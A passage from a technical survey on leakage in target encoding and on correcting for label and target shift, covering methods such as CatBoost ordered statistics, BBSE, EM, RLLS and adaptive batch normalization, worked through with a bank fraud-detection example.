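Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared four of these encodings on eight data sets, with the rest of CatBoost unchanged. The table gives the increase in log loss relative to ordered statistics.

| Data set | In-sample | Holdout | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +1.1% | +2.1% | +5.5% |
| Amazon | +40% | +8.3% | +4.5% |
| Click | +13% | +1.5% | +2.7% |
| Appetency | +24% | +1.6% | +8.5% |
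| Churn | +12% | +0.9% | +1.6% |
| Internet | +33% | +2.6% | +27% |
| Upselling | +57% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| Kick | +22% | +1.3% | +3.7% |

Ordered statistics had the lowest log loss on all eight datasets, and holdout encoding came second on six. In-sample encoding usually did worse than leave-one-out encoding, but it did better on Adult. All of Adult's categories are large, so in-sample encoding does little harm there, while leave-one-out encoding has the constant-column problem.

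CatBoost's developers ran this test on their own method and left out k-fold cross-fitting. The benchmark by Pargent and colleagues partly fills that gap. Their best encoder combined five folds with a statistical model that chooses the amount of smoothing automatically, and it ranked first for four of the five learning algorithms. Using ten folds instead of five often brought no improvement. On the two data sets with the most categories, the same encoder without folds overfitted severely, which suggests that smoothing alone does not prevent overfitting when there are very many categories.

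More recent work has not settled whether k-fold or ordered encoding performs better. On their fraud data, Han and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.957 for five-fold target encoding and 0.960 for CatBoost. The gap in area under the precision-recall curve was wider, at 0.780 against 0.822. But they used the target codes with LightGBM instead of CatBoost, so the encoding may not explain the difference. Their folds also mixed earlier and later payments, which may have inflated the scores for target encoding.

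K-fold encoding is now routine in systems for tabular data. *TabPrep* (2026) uses it for columns with many categories and drops the original column by default. *TILE* (2026), which feeds text columns to pretrained table models, uses five folds and applies the encoding only to columns where more than 10% of the entries have a value that occurs at least twice.

### Prediction shift in boosting

In the CatBoost paper, Prokhorenkova and colleagues identify a related leak in gradient boosting. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the previous trees. Those previous trees learned from the labels of the same rows, so their errors on training rows are not typical of their errors on new rows. The researchers call the resulting difference in the model's outputs between training rows and new rows prediction shift.

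They prove that it occurs in a small example. Two independent yes/no features, each equal to 1 half the time, determine the label exactly: y = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. The model has two trees with one split each, the first on x₁ and the second on x₂. If each tree learns from its own sample of n rows, the model is correct on average, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as n grows. If both learn from the same n rows, the average model is off by a further

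−c₂(x₂ − ½) / (n − 1).

It therefore understates the effect of x₂ by a fraction 1/(n − 1), which is 10% with 11 rows and 0.1% with 1,001.

The remedy, ordered boosting, measures the error on each row with a model trained only on earlier rows. It has to use the same random order as the encoding. Otherwise a row's label could affect the prediction for that row through the codes of the rows that trained the model.

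Ordered boosting has a modest benefit. Using ordinary boosting instead, still with ordered codes, raised log loss by 3.9% on Internet, which has about 10,000 rows, and by 1.1% on Adult. On the other seven data sets, the change was between −0.6% and +0.6%. The developers attribute this pattern to data set size, since the theorem predicts more bias in small samples, but Amazon has fewer rows than Adult, and ordinary boosting did slightly better than ordered boosting on it. Ordered boosting also took about 1.7 times as long. In-sample encoding is a larger problem, raising log loss by up to 57%.

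### Evaluation rows that help to fit the encoder

A different leak affects model evaluation. To estimate performance on new data, analysts hold back some labelled rows, or use cross-validation, which holds back each fold in turn. If the held-back rows are also used to fit the encoder, they are no longer new to it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) calls this test-to-train leakage. It corrupts the test itself, whereas an own-label leak damages the model and a clean test set exposes the damage, as in the drop from 86% to 63% above.

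When the whole data set is encoded before it is split, every row's code contains that row's own label, in both the training and test parts. The model therefore relies too much on the encoded column, and the test score is inflated because the test codes contain the same leak. Since the codes have the same distribution given the label in both parts, the problem doesn't show until the model is applied to new rows.

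The general rule in scikit-learn's user guide is to "never call fit on the test data". The guide illustrates it with 200 rows of 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier should do better than chance. Using all 200 rows to select the 25 features most closely related to the label, before splitting the data, gives a test accuracy of 0.76. Using only the training rows to select them gives 0.5.

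For target encoding, the rule leads to two levels of folds. The outer level holds back rows for evaluation. The inner level splits the remaining rows to produce the codes the model trains on, and a table computed from all the remaining rows encodes the held-back ones. The procedure restarts for each outer fold. A scikit-learn *Pipeline*, which chains the encoder and the model into one object, does this automatically.

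How much a violation matters depends mainly on whether the encoder uses labels. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran pairs of five-fold cross-validations on 2,047 data sets, with each pair differing only in one deliberate leak. Roth measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fitting a scaler on all rows changed AUC by less than 0.001, a principal-component projection by 0.001, and a numbering of categories that ignores labels by 0.0006. Roth gives 0.005 as the bound for all such steps. A chain of scaling, encoding and projection slightly exceeded it, with a change of −0.007, but that leak lowered the score.

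Roth found that fitting target encoding on all rows raised AUC by an average of 0.021 across the 1,208 data sets with categorical features, and that AUC rose on 80% of them. This error is substantial, but only about half the 0.040 Roth found for another common mistake, choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores. All these comparisons used random splits; Roth examined time-ordered data separately.

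Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar contrast in 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets. Scaling on all rows changed AUC by −0.0001 and filling in missing values by −0.001, while target encoding raised it by 0.024 on average. This last figure is close to Roth's partly by coincidence. Sharma encoded a random column with about five rows per category, so the whole gain was spurious, whereas Roth used each data set's real categories. Sharma's gains from target encoding ranged from almost nothing on a data set where the clean AUC was already near 1 to 0.098 on another.

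Sharma then varied category size, using logistic regression. The inflation fell from 0.059 with about two rows per category to 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. The decline roughly follows 1/(n + a), the formula for the weight of a row's own label.

### Small samples and label-free steps

Fitting scalers and projections on all rows is not safe in general, despite their near-zero results. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that steps that never use a label can still make a score too high or too low. Moscovich and Rosset also reviewed 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, and found that seven had applied such steps to all the data beforehand.

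One of the paper's examples is the grouping of rare categories. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with a fixed label value drawn from a standard normal distribution. An encoder merges every category that appears only once into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts 0. The analyst has 21 rows and evaluates the model by leaving out one at a time, but counts the categories on all 21. If the held-back row's category appears once among the other 20 rows, the held-back row raises the count to two and keeps the category out of the "rare" group. A new row would not affect the count. The paper's formulas give an estimated mean squared error of 0.36, while the true one is 0.72. With 201 rows, the bias is below 0.001.

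The error can also make the validation score too pessimistic. In a simulation with 100 features and 20 to 25 training rows, Moscovich and Rosset kept the eight features with the highest variance across the training and validation rows combined. The model then scored worse than always predicting zero, although it did better than that on new data. For a simplified version of this setup, they prove that the bias shrinks to zero as the number of rows grows with the number of features fixed, and that it grows without limit if the number of features grows instead.

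These results are compatible with Roth's, because the expected bias is on the order of the number of features divided by the number of rows, and Roth's median data set had 1,901 rows and 18 features. When Roth cut the data sets down to 50 rows, the inflation from scaling reached 0.005. Fitting a scaler on all rows is a negligible fault for a bank with millions of payments, but in a genetic study with 50 patients, even steps that don't use the label need the same care as target encoding.

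### When the deployment data differ anyway

Out-of-fold encoding makes training rows resemble new rows from the same distribution. The CatBoost argument starts from the assumption that new rows come from that distribution, and Sasse and colleagues apply the same condition to any performance estimate from held-out data.

The method can do little once the condition fails, as the bank's merchant category A shows. Without smoothing, each label among A's 240 training payments contributes 1/240, or about 0.004, to A's code. The rise in fraud from 10% to 30% makes that code wrong by 0.31, whether or not the bank used folds. Folds also don't help when fraud moves from A to B. Ordered statistics don't help in either case, because their order is random and carries no information about real time. This doesn't apply to encodings computed only from past events.

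A mismatch caused by the encoding procedure needs a different repair from one caused by a change in the payments. To tell them apart, the bank can hold back a random sample of labelled payments from the training period, which come from the same distribution as the training rows. If, among payments with the same label, the codes are distributed differently in the training rows and the held-back sample, the encoding procedure is causing the mismatch, and the bank can correct it without new data. If the codes agree there and the model fails only on later payments, the payments themselves have changed.

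## Keeping the encoder fixed and correcting for class proportions

Under target shift, the features from a frozen encoder keep their distribution within each class because the encoder is a fixed function, so only the label frequencies need updating. With k labels, this means estimating k − 1 numbers, regardless of how many columns the data have or how complicated the encoder is. The bank needs to estimate only the new fraud rate, which it can do from unlabelled payments once enough have come in.

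### From a count of flags to a fraud rate

Suppose the bank flags every payment in category A. In the training data, this flags 60% of frauds and 20% of legitimate payments. After the target shift, it flags 32% of all payments. If q is the new fraud rate, then

0.6·q + 0.2·(1 − q) = 0.32,

so q = 0.12/0.4 = 0.30. The 60% and 20% come from labelled training data and still hold after the shift. The 32% is a count that needs no labels.

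Epidemiologists used this calculation in the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues gave it the name black box shift estimation (BBSE), together with bounds on its error. For any number of labels, it solves the linear system

C·w = μ.

The entry of the confusion matrix C in row i and column j is the share of training rows that the classifier puts in class i and whose true label is j. The vector μ holds the share of new rows that the classifier puts in each class, and w holds the unknown prior ratios. For the bank, the two equations are

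0.06·w(fraud) + 0.18·w(legitimate) = 0.32
0.04·w(fraud) + 0.72·w(legitimate) = 0.68,

with the solution w(fraud) = 3 and w(legitimate) = 7/9. In small samples a ratio can come out negative, and BBSE then sets it to zero.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, because C records its errors, but the classifier's output has to differ between classes. If the bank flagged only payments with a code above 0.5, it would flag nothing before or after the shift, and C would have a row of zeros. The bank can avoid this problem by averaging the codes instead of counting flags. The average code is 0.171 among training frauds, 0.092 among legitimate training payments and 0.116 among the new payments, which again gives a fraud rate of about 30%.

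The bank can then use the ratios to correct the model's output, multiplying the probability of each label by its ratio and rescaling. For A's code of 0.25, the multiplication gives 0.75 for fraud and 0.583 for legitimate. Rescaling then gives a fraud probability of 0.5625, which is A's true fraud rate in the shifted data. Alternatively, the bank can retrain the model with a weight of 3 on each training fraud and 7/9 on each legitimate payment. The 60 frauds in A then count as 180 and the 180 legitimate payments as 140, exactly as in the shifted data.

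Correcting the output takes less computation than retraining, but it needs accurate probabilities from the model, even if the ratios came from BBSE, which does not need them. Retraining avoids that requirement and can also help a model too simple to fit the data everywhere, because the weights move its best fit towards the new mix of classes. However, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that such weights have had less effect than expected in deep neural networks.

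### Using the scores themselves

Counting flags ignores the difference between a payment scored 0.51 and one scored 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a procedure that uses the scores directly:

1. Start with the class proportions of the training data.
2. Correct the score of every new row, using the current estimate of the new proportions to compute the prior ratios.
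3. Average the corrected scores. The averages are the next estimate of the proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, so the likelihood of the new data under the estimated proportions never falls from one round to the next. For the bank, the codes of the new payments average 0.116, so the estimated fraud rate rises from 0.10 to 0.116. The next round gives 0.132, and the tenth gives 0.24. The estimate converges to 0.30, where the corrected scores, 0.5625 in A and 0.176 in B, average 0.30 over the new payments. Convergence is slow because the merchant category is weak evidence of fraud.

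The researchers tested both methods on an artificial problem with two classes and 20 features. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true share |
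|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

When the shares had shifted, both methods underestimated the change, though EM did so by less. EM still recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true share would have given. It needed at most five rounds, because this network separated the classes far better than a merchant category does. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy* (Latinne and colleagues, 2001) reports that the same procedure raised the classification rate of a logistic regression by 5.8% on a practical problem, labelling maps from remote-sensing data.

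Saerens and colleagues also proposed a test of whether the class proportions have changed. If they have not, twice the log of the likelihood ratio between the new and old proportions follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. In their experiment, the test was significant in all ten runs at every shifted share and in none at the unshifted share of 50%.

### Calibration

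EM treats the scores as probabilities, so it relies on their calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, a quarter of the payments it scores at 0.25 are fraudulent. Neural networks are often overconfident, and Alexandari and colleagues found that correcting this first makes a large difference to EM. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calibrate the model on held-out labelled rows.
2. Average the calibrated scores on those rows, and use the averages as the training proportions.
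3. Estimate the new proportions by EM or any other optimizer.
4. Correct the predictions with the resulting ratios.

Temperature scaling, the usual calibration method for neural networks, divides all the model's log-scale scores by one constant. This makes the model less confident but can leave its average prediction for a class too high or too low. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a constant for each class, which removes most of this error. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling, a logistic regression on the model's score.

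The second step estimates the share of frauds in the training data from the model's scores, even though the bank knows that share, because the model may be slightly miscalibrated. Suppose its scores average 0.15 when 10% of payments are fraudulent, and nothing has shifted. If EM starts from 0.10, its first round moves the estimate to 0.15. If it starts from 0.15, the estimate stays there, so the prior ratios stay at 1 and the predictions do not change. Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM leaves predictions on unshifted data unchanged only if it starts from the average score.

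They also resolved a concern raised in the 2002 paper, that EM might stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the proportions, so it is concave and any maximum is global. In their tests on handwritten digits, photographs of objects and images of diabetic eye disease, EM with bias-corrected calibration did better than BBSE and its regularized successor.

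*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference by showing that BBSE is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a very coarse form of calibration, which gives all rows with the same predicted class the same probabilities. This discards the finer differences between rows, so BBSE needs more data to reach the same precision. EM converges to the true proportions if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Any remaining miscalibration adds a separate term to the error.

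In a pipeline with target encoding, calibration and the confusion matrix require rows that were not used to fit either the model or the encoder's table, because in-sample codes would distort the measured error rates.

### When the proportions are hard to recover

The confusion-matrix calculation divides by the difference between two flagging rates, which was 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for category A. In a sample of 1,000 new payments, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.4 gives the fraud rate a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is tolerable.

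Now suppose the bank uses a different flag that picks out 22% of frauds and 20% of legitimate payments. The standard error of the flagged share is similar, at 1.3 points, but dividing by the gap between the two rates, 0.02, turns it into 64 points. The estimate could then take almost any value. The gap is also uncertain. With 100 training frauds, the rate of 22% has a standard error of about 4 points, twice the gap, so the estimated gap may be zero or negative.

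The matrix C is then nearly singular, meaning that its columns are almost multiples of each other. The bound on the squared error of w that Lipton and colleagues prove is proportional to

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖²·log n / n + k·log m / m),

for n training rows, m new rows and k labels, where σ is the smallest singular value of C. For the flag on category A, σ is 0.048. For the weak flag, it is 0.0024, which makes 1/σ² about 400 times as large. A perfect classifier would have a σ equal to the share of the rarest class, or 0.1 for the bank, so rare classes are hard to track even with an excellent model.

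Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, made the estimate more stable by pulling it towards "no shift". Their method, RLLS, estimates θ = w − 1, which is zero when nothing has changed, by minimizing

‖C·θ − b‖ + Δ·‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the new and old shares of each predicted class, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. It then sets w = 1 + λ·θ. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when there are few data. In one version of the rule, λ is 1 if the number of new rows is at least

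1 / [θ_max² · (σ − 1/√n)²],

apart from logarithmic factors, and 0 otherwise. Here θ_max is the largest shift the analyst wants to guard against. With 10,000 labelled payments and a shift as large as the bank's, the threshold is about 170 new payments.

In tests on digits and photographs, partially applying the weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights when new data were scarce. With regularization, however, an estimate close to "no shift" can also mean that the data contained too little information.

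More data does not help if different proportions produce the same distribution of encoded features. The new feature distribution is a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions,

Q(x) = Σ_y w(y) · P(y) · P(x|y),

and the weights are unique if those distributions are linearly independent, as Wen, Betken and Hang (2023), in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation*, explain. That means no class may look exactly like a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, it is enough that their distributions differ.

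An encoder can destroy this property. Suppose the bank distinguishes legitimate payments, stolen cards and refund abuse, and A's share in these classes is 20%, 60% and 40%. If the encoder keeps only the distinction between A and B, an overall share of 32% for A is consistent with 30% stolen cards and no refund abuse, with 60% refund abuse and no stolen cards, and with many mixtures in between. Raw features that distinguish the three classes would have determined the class proportions. A projection that drops the only direction separating frauds from legitimate payments is worse still, because the encoded data do not change when fraud increases.

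The estimators also require every label in the deployment data to have occurred in the training data. If P(X|Y) has changed, all of them can return a precise but wrong answer.

### Matching distributions and numerical labels

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, the 2013 paper behind the names of the shifts, estimated the weights without a classifier. The 2013 method works with a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two points. For each place in feature space, the kernel mean of a data set gives the average similarity of that place to the data. With a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same kernel mean only if they are identical. The method chooses the weights that minimize

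‖ (1/n)·Σ_i w(y_i)·K(·, x_i) − (1/m)·Σ_j K(·, x′_j) ‖²,

so that the weighted training data resemble the new data x′ as closely as possible. The direct approach compares every row with every other, which becomes impractical for large data sets, and it works less well in high dimensions.

Wen and colleagues match labels instead of features. If the weights are right, then for every label y,

P(y) = average over new rows of [ P(y|x) / Σ_k w(k)·P(k|x) ].

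For the bank, the quantity in brackets for fraud is 0.1875 in A and 0.0588 in B, which averages to the old fraud rate of 10%. In 2023, their method had lower errors than kernel matching and maximum likelihood, especially with many classes. But multiplying both sides of the equation by w(y) gives the condition under which EM stops, so their method and EM should reach the same answer when given the same probabilities P(y|x). The lower errors therefore probably come from the kernel logistic regression that supplies those probabilities.

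Kernel matching has the advantage that it also works for numerical labels, such as house prices. A confusion matrix has no direct equivalent there, because the prior ratio is a whole function w(y) instead of a few numbers. The features reveal it only through

Q(x) / P(x) = E[w(Y) | X = x],

the average of the ratio over training houses with the same features. This averaging blurs detail. If the features determine a price only to within 20%, a sharp increase in sales at one price shows up as a broad, low bump. Undoing the blur also amplifies noise, so the estimate needs regularization.

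Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, determined how fast such an estimate can improve. With n rows, the error of their estimator shrinks like

n^(−ι / (2ι + 2)),

where ι measures the smoothness of the ratio, and no method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. For ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Even for an extremely smooth ratio, it takes slightly more than four times as much. They also show what this means for a regression retrained with the estimated weights. If enough data went into estimating the ratio, the regression learns as fast as it would without a shift. With too few, the error in the ratio dominates. Earlier theory either assumed that the ratio was known or showed only that the error eventually vanishes.

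Sometimes the user needs only a summary of the new population, such as its average house price. Averaging the model's predictions on the new houses would give a biased answer, because those predictions reflect the old distribution of prices. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build on an estimator that corrects this bias even from a wrong guess for the ratio, though a poor guess makes the result imprecise. They apply that estimator to the ratio itself. The density of new prices near a given value is approximately the average of a function concentrated around that value, so the estimator can handle it like any other average. This turns the guess into a consistent estimate of the ratio, and another pass makes the estimate statistically efficient, with the smallest possible variance in large samples.

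### New estimators and a hard test

EM needs accurate probabilities for every class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposed LEIP, which needs only the most probable label of each row to be right after the correction. LEIP first counts the predicted labels of the rows with the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining rows in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each one with the proportions counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. It ends by correcting all the rows with the final proportions. On digits and photographs, LEIP consistently gave better estimates than EM under several calibration methods and degrees of shift.

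LEIP assumes that the model is confident and right about most rows, which is reasonable for clear photographs but not for fraud. Both of the bank's merchant codes are below 0.5, so LEIP would count every payment as legitimate and estimate a fraud rate of zero. EM and BBSE find the correct rate of 30% from the same codes.

*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, October 2026) tested the older estimators under much less favourable conditions. It used a frozen encoder to place labelled training points and unlabelled new points in the same space. Optimal transport then spreads the weight of the training points over the new points, minimising the total squared distance weighted by the amount moved. Each new point takes the label from which it receives the most weight. Every training point has the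 same weight by default, so a class that was rare in training but is common in the new data has too little weight to cover its new points, even when the encoder separates it well.

The remedy is to give each class a total weight equal to its share of the new data. The table shows the percentage of new points labeled correctly for each source of that share.

| Source of the class proportions | Single-cell data | Office-Home |
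|---|---|---|
| Training data | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| All classes assumed equal | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| BBSE | 45.1% | 48.6% |
| RLLS | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| EM | 40.9% | 51.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 61.6% | 51.8% |
| JCPOT, a transport-based estimate | 59.5% | 53.7% |
| True proportions | 71.8% | 60.6% |

On the single-cell data, BBSE, RLLS and EM closed only 4.7% to 17.8% of the gap between the training proportions and the true ones. Assuming that all cell types were equally common worked better than any of the three. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in different styles, the three methods closed 29% to 43% of the gap.

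Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues attribute the poor results to a change in P(X|Y), which the estimators assume stays fixed when the proportions change. The training cells came from tissue that had been taken apart before sequencing, while the new cells were measured in intact tissue, so the same type of cell looks different in the two data sets. The nearly identical results of BBSE and RLLS fit this explanation, since regularization reduces the effect of noise but does not correct for a violated assumption. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the estimators perform under genuine target shift. It does show how much accuracy they can lose when the measuring process changes along with the proportions, and that knowing the true proportions still helps in that case. A rough estimate can help too, since moving 30% of the way from the old proportions to the true ones closed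 half of the gap.

### One stale column

Correcting the overall fraud rate is sometimes not enough. In the bank's conditional shift, fraud moved from category A to category B while the overall rate stayed at 10%. A single prior ratio for the whole data set can't correct for this, because the correct ratio is 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. But if the other features still behave as before, the bank can estimate a separate ratio for each category.

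*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) proposes the Conditional Probability Shift Model, which allows P(Y|Z) to change for one or a few chosen features Z but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features X given both Y and Z stays the same. In the paper's example, a disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the training data, and 10% and 50% in the new data. The symptoms at a given age, with or without the disease, are unchanged. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both datasets, so a method that corrects only for target shift would make no correction.

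The same use of Bayes' rule as before gives

Q(y|x, z) = P(y|x, z)·r(y, z) / Σ_k P(k|x, z)·r(k, z), where r(y, z) = Q(y|z) / P(y|z).

If Z is a target-encoded column, its table estimates P(Y=1|z), so the column becomes stale when P(Y|Z) changes. The correction accounts for that change without altering the table. It also does not depend on how common each category is, so it still works if some merchants become busier.

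The bank can do this with the sensor reading from its payment terminals. In both categories, the reading is above 60 for 84% of frauds and 16% of legitimate payments. After fraud has moved, the share of readings above 60 falls from 33% to 21% in A and rises from 19% to 24% in B. Solving the flag equation separately in each category gives the true new fraud rates, about 7% in A and 11% in B. The bank has therefore detected the reversal in risk without any new labels. This works only because the sensor provides evidence of fraud beyond the merchant category. If the stale column were the only feature, the new payments would contain no information about the categories' new fraud rates.

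With many categories, separate equations would give very noisy estimates for the small categories. The model therefore uses a logistic regression on Z for Q(y|z), or a multinomial one if there are more than two labels, and fits it by EM. Each round uses the current regression to correct the score of every new row, then refits the regression to the corrected scores. A regression with few parameters lets categories share information, but it can miss a change confined to one category.

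Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the model on records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, with age as Z. In one experiment on chronic lung disease, they sampled the training data so that 10% of patients under 60 and 10% of those over 60 had the disease. In the new data, the rate was still 10% in the younger group but 80% in the older group. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the method classified correctly.

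| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.524 |
| BBSE with retraining | 0.623 |
| EM for target shift | 0.635 |
| SEES | 0.774 |
| Conditional Probability Shift Model | 0.842 |

SEES, an earlier method, allows the joint distribution of Y and Z to change and finds weights that make the training features match the new ones. It usually did better than the new model when the disease was more common in training, and slightly better when the classifier was a neural network instead of logistic regression. The new model took 91 seconds with logistic regression, compared with 429 seconds for SEES and 0.12 seconds for ordinary EM.

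The experiment sampled patients by age and disease only, so the model's assumption held by construction. The advantage over ordinary EM shows what the bank could gain if it knows which column has shifted. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to find that column from the data, and how much accuracy the correction loses when the other features have also shifted slightly.

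## Re-estimating the encoder's statistics on new inputs

Correcting for class proportions does not help when the measuring process changes. The software update in the bank's payment terminals, for example, turned every sensor reading x into 1.2x + 3. The bank can correct for this change without labels by recomputing the scaler's mean and standard deviation on the new readings.

### When re-standardizing undoes the change

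Let m and s be the training mean and standard deviation, and suppose the instrument now reports x′ = a·x + b, with a > 0, for a case that would once have given x. If the mix of cases is the same as before, the new readings have mean a·m + b and standard deviation a·s. Standardizing with these values gives

(x′ − a·m − b) / (a·s) = (a·x − a·m) / (a·s) = (x − m) / s,

which is exactly what the model would have received before the change. The bank doesn't need to know a or b. In its data the mean rises from 52 to 65.4 and the standard deviation from 11.7 to 14.0. A typical legitimate payment now reads 63 and a typical fraud 87, and the re-estimated scaler maps them to −0.17 and 1.54, as in training.

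Re-estimating the statistics works only if the instrument changes every case in the same way and the underlying readings still have mean m and standard deviation s. The second condition fails when fraud becomes more common. If fraud rises from 10% to 30% in the month of the update, the readings would have averaged 56 even with the old software, and the re-estimated scaler subtracts the effect of the extra fraud along with the effect of the software. A typical fraud then has a scaled value of 1.03 instead of 1.54. The model should flag payments more readily when there is more fraud, but its threshold now corresponds to a reading of 65 in the old units instead of 60, so the bank catches 68% of frauds instead of 84%.

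### Batch normalization in a trained network

Many image-recognition networks contain dozens of scalers. A batch normalization layer takes the values h in one channel, which record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in an image, and replaces them with

γ·(h − μ)/σ + β.

The network learns γ and β. During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and the network stores running averages of them. Adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) replaces the stored averages with values computed on deployment images and keeps all the learned weights unchanged. Test-time normalization does this separately for each incoming batch.

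Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, point out that the algebra for the scaler applies to every channel. If a shift turns h into a·h + b at all positions in all images, AdaBN inverts it exactly. They measured the percentage of images that networks of the time classified correctly:

| Images | Stored statistics | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (unshifted) | 94.8 | 92.8 |
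| ImageNet (unshifted) | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.2 | 60.9 |

The corrupted sets contain 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity. This damage changes textures and contrast across the whole image, which is close to the ideal case for re-estimating statistics. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure, so its images differ in subtler ways that new means and variances can't undo.

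AdaBN lost accuracy on unshifted images because it corrected for a harmless difference in how the training and test images were prepared. For CIFAR-10, the training images were randomly cropped and padded with black, while the test images were whole. When Burns and Steinhardt computed the new statistics on images cropped as in training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to 94.8%. On ImageNet-C, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%.

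AdaBN also fails when a shift affects only part of the image. Replacing all but the central quarter of the area of CIFAR-10 images with a black border reduced accuracy to 65.0% with stored statistics and 52.5% with AdaBN. The border changes each channel's average, so AdaBN rescales the centre of the image even though it had not changed.

More recently, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found in standard tests that updating the statistics in the "teacher", a copy of the model that guides the adaptation, gives better overall performance than keeping them fixed. But the batches must be large enough. The mean of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n, so if a scaler is re-estimated from 16 payments, its mean is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation. On microscope images of cells, *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation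 for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) reports that methods using test-time statistics became erratic and less accurate with small batches, while methods with frozen statistics gave the same results at any batch size.

### How re-estimation turns target shift into conditional shift

Burns and Steinhardt illustrate the danger with two normal distributions. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and x is normally distributed with mean 2y and variance 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. It is wrong when x falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time.

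Then the share of the −1 class rises to 7/8. Nothing changes within either class, so a frozen encoder with the same classifier still has an error rate of 2.3%. But the overall mean falls from 0 to −1.5. Re-estimation adds 1.5 to every value to restore the mean to 0, which moves the −1 class from −2 to −0.5 and the +1 class from 2 to 3.5. This puts 31% of the −1 cases above zero. Because the −1 class makes up 7/8 of the data, the total error is about 27%. Matching the variance as well doesn't change the error, because rescaling around zero preserves every sign.

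Keeping the encoder and moving the threshold works much better. The log-odds of +1 at x are 4x − log 7 after the shift, so the best threshold is (log 7)/4, or about 0.49. The error is then about 1.4%, which is lower than before the shift because the classes are less balanced.

In general, **re-estimation turns target shift into conditional shift of the encoded features**. If μ_y is the training mean of class y, recentring moves every class by

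−Σ_y [Q(y) − P(y)]·μ_y,

where P and Q are the label shares in the training and deployment data. The raw features had the same distribution within each class before and after the shift, but the encoded features do not. The lemma for fixed encoders no longer applies, because training and deployment data have passed through different functions. Strictly speaking, the encoded data show generalized target shift, since the label proportions still differ as well.

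Realigning the mean also interferes with the correction for class proportions. If the analyst realigns the mean and then uses the threshold of 0.49, the error is still 14%. This assumes the analyst knows the new proportions. Estimating them from the classifier's confusion matrix on the realigned data would give a share of 39% for +1 instead of 12.5%, because realignment hides most of the change.

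A change in the mix of cases within a class can have the same effect. In another of Burns and Steinhardt's examples, half the cases of class −1 lie around −9 and half around −1. If the first group grows to three quarters, the class mean falls from −5 to −7. Realigning the mean to −5 moves the second group from −1 to +1, across the boundary, although the label proportions are unchanged.

### Missing classes and late layers

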